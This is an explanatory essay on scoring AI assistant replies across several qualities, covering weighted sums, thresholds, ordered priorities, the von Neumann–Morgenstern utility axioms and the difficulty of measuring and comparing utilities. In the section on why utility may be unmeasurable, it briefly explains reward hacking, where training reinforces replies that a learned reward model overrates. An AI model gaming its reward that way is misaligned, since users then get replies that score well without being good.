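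Even with carefully chosen weights, a weighted sum can never pick some reasonable options. Suppose an evaluator scores three replies for correctness and engagement. Reply A gets (0.9, 0.2), reply B gets (0.2, 0.9), and reply C gets (0.5, 0.5). With a weight w between 0 and 1, the total is

S = w × correctness + (1 − w) × engagement

| Weight on correctness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
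| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

C never wins, because its total is always 0.5. The totals for A and B add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is always 0.55 or more. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both qualities, and plenty of users would choose C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the same limitation in training language models, where fixed weights can't reach options on the parts of the trade-off curve that bend inwards.

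A developer who cares only about averages over many conversations has a reason to pass over C. An assistant that gave A half the time and B half the time would average 0.55 on both qualities, which is better than always giving C. But each user would get either a dull answer or a wrong one.

Other formulas do rank C highest. Scoring each reply by its weaker quality gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and multiplying the two qualities gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.25. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which is about improving the software around AI agents, uses a version of the first formula, scoring each option by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal. It adds that this matters only when the goals conflict. In one of its tests, a single option was best on both measures, so a weighted sum would have found it too. The example with three replies is therefore an argument against adding qualities up, and a developer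 who accepts it can still use a single score.

### Thresholds and ordered priorities

A threshold sets a minimum for one quality, and whatever passes is then compared on the others. If correctness must be at least 0.4, A and C pass, and C wins on engagement. If it must be at least 0.6, only A passes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies this approach to training, setting minimums for some rewards and combining the rest in a weighted sum. If a minimum applies to the assistant's average, though, many safe replies can make up for a few dangerous ones.

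A training reward can also consist entirely of thresholds. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a role-play chatbot whose reward is the lowest score on three pass-or-fail checks, for format, length and variety. A reply gets 0 whether it fails one check or all three, so fixing only some of the failures doesn't raise the reward.

Thresholds prevent a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another, but they can make a very small difference decisive. If the minimum is 0.4, a reply that scores 0.39 loses to one that scores 0.41 however much better it is otherwise, and ordinary disagreement between raters could easily account for a gap that small. Choosing the minimum is also as much a judgment as choosing a weight.

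Ordered priorities go further. The evaluator compares correctness first and looks at engagement only to break a tie, which makes A the winner. With finely graded scores, exact ties almost never happen, so engagement would hardly ever count. The natural repair is to treat small differences in correctness as ties, but that can send the evaluator round in a circle. Suppose differences under 0.05 count as ties:

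| Reply | Correctness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.58 | 0.3 |

The evaluator prefers X to Y for its engagement, because their correctness counts as tied, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But the evaluator prefers Z to X for its correctness, because a difference of 0.08 is too large to ignore. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, even though one evaluator made them all by following one clear rule.

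### The case for one number

A developer can publish sixteen measures but can release only one version as the default. Meta had three candidates and had to settle on one. An assistant also has to settle on one reply each time it answers, and the usual training methods require a judgment about which of several replies to make more likely. Without an overall score, someone still has to weigh the measures against each other, perhaps in a meeting. A written formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

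If someone can consistently rank a finite set of options, it is always possible to assign numbers that reproduce the ranking, with 1 for the worst option, 2 for the next, and so on. But an assistant chooses a reply rather than a finished conversation, and each reply could lead to different conversations with different probabilities. A ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether a likely small benefit is worth a small risk of disaster.

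The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They considered someone choosing between gambles, which here means chances of having different conversations, and asked what follows if the choices obey a few rules. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
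- **Transitivity:** someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** if X is at least as good as Y, it stays so when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome.

Anyone whose choices obey all four behaves as if they gave each conversation a single number u, its utility, and always picked the gamble with the highest average u. In the football example, giving the clarifying question a utility of 0.9 meant that the user would be equally happy with the question or with a guess that had an 80% chance of being right.

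The theorem doesn't require qualities or turns to add up. The number u applies to the whole conversation, so it can be low whenever the advice is wrong, however pleasant the rest was. The theorem is also consistent with the case of the traveller who got no benefit from the right platform after taking the wrong train. Much of the evidence against averages of turns and weighted sums therefore doesn't count against using a single number.

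### Which axioms the evidence puts in doubt

Transitivity is the most doubtful condition, but mainly for groups, whose majority preferences can form the cycles described earlier. The theorem is about a single chooser, and a vote among users doesn't behave like one. A developer could still have consistent preferences about how to treat users who disagree. There is less evidence that individuals violate transitivity. A rater who follows the rule that treats small differences as ties would have cyclic preferences, but the studies of conversations described so far didn't check for cycles in individual raters' preferences.

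Completeness looks more plausible than one might expect. Finch and colleagues asked students which of two conversations had the higher overall quality and allowed ties. The students gave a definite answer for at least 184 of the 200 pairs. But being able to answer isn't quite the same as having a preference. Someone who calls a blunt reply and a gentle one a tie might find them equally good or might be unable to compare them. Slightly improving one of the replies would help to tell which. Someone who found them equally good should now prefer the improved one, while someone who couldn't compare them may still have no answer.

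The continuity axiom fails for anyone who puts safety strictly first. Such a person would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous advice to get a much more useful assistant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups its criteria because clinicians do treat some errors as impossible to make up for. But anyone who releases an assistant accepts some risk of dangerous advice, so such a strict preference is probably rare. A very large penalty for dangerous advice would lead to nearly the same choices without violating the axiom.

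A preference for variety violates the independence axiom. Suppose a developer thinks that comparing time to a river is as good a metaphor as comparing it to a thief. Independence implies that an assistant that always uses the river is as good as one that uses each metaphor half the time. Most developers would prefer the mixture, because they don't want every user to get the same answer. They can satisfy the axiom by applying u to all of the assistant's conversations together, but then no conversation has its own score.

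All four axioms also assume that the person already has one set of preferences. In the chatbot studies described earlier, the wording of the question affected how much readers agreed, and length seemed to matter more when raters saw two chatbots side by side. If the method of asking changes the answer, the theorem gives a different u for each method and no way to choose between them.

### Why the number may be unmeasurable

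Even if a user obeys every axiom, so that u exists, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. In principle, someone could find u by offering the user different gambles between conversations until they were indifferent. But the user would need to know how each conversation turned out, including whether the advice worked, and there are far too many possible conversations to ask about. Developers instead ask about a tiny sample, soon after the reply, and fit a model to predict the rest. Training then reinforces replies that the model overrates, which is how reward hacking starts.

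Utilities also have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 10 doesn't change any of their choices, but it can change the result when a developer adds up different people's utilities. If one user values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 1, the totals are tied. If the second user's numbers are multiplied by 10, B wins 10 to 1, although neither user has changed. The developer can't tell from anyone's choices which version is right, so they have to decide how much each person counts.

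People and models use the same scale differently, so giving everyone the same scale doesn't make their scores comparable. The three LLM judges in *HealthBench-Psych* ranked the 20 models in almost the same order, but the most lenient judge's scores were about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest judge's. The gap between the first and fifth models was only 0.017. Flathers and colleagues could correct for the difference between judges because all three had scored the same replies. But users each have their own conversations, so a 4 from one and a 3 from another may describe the same experience.
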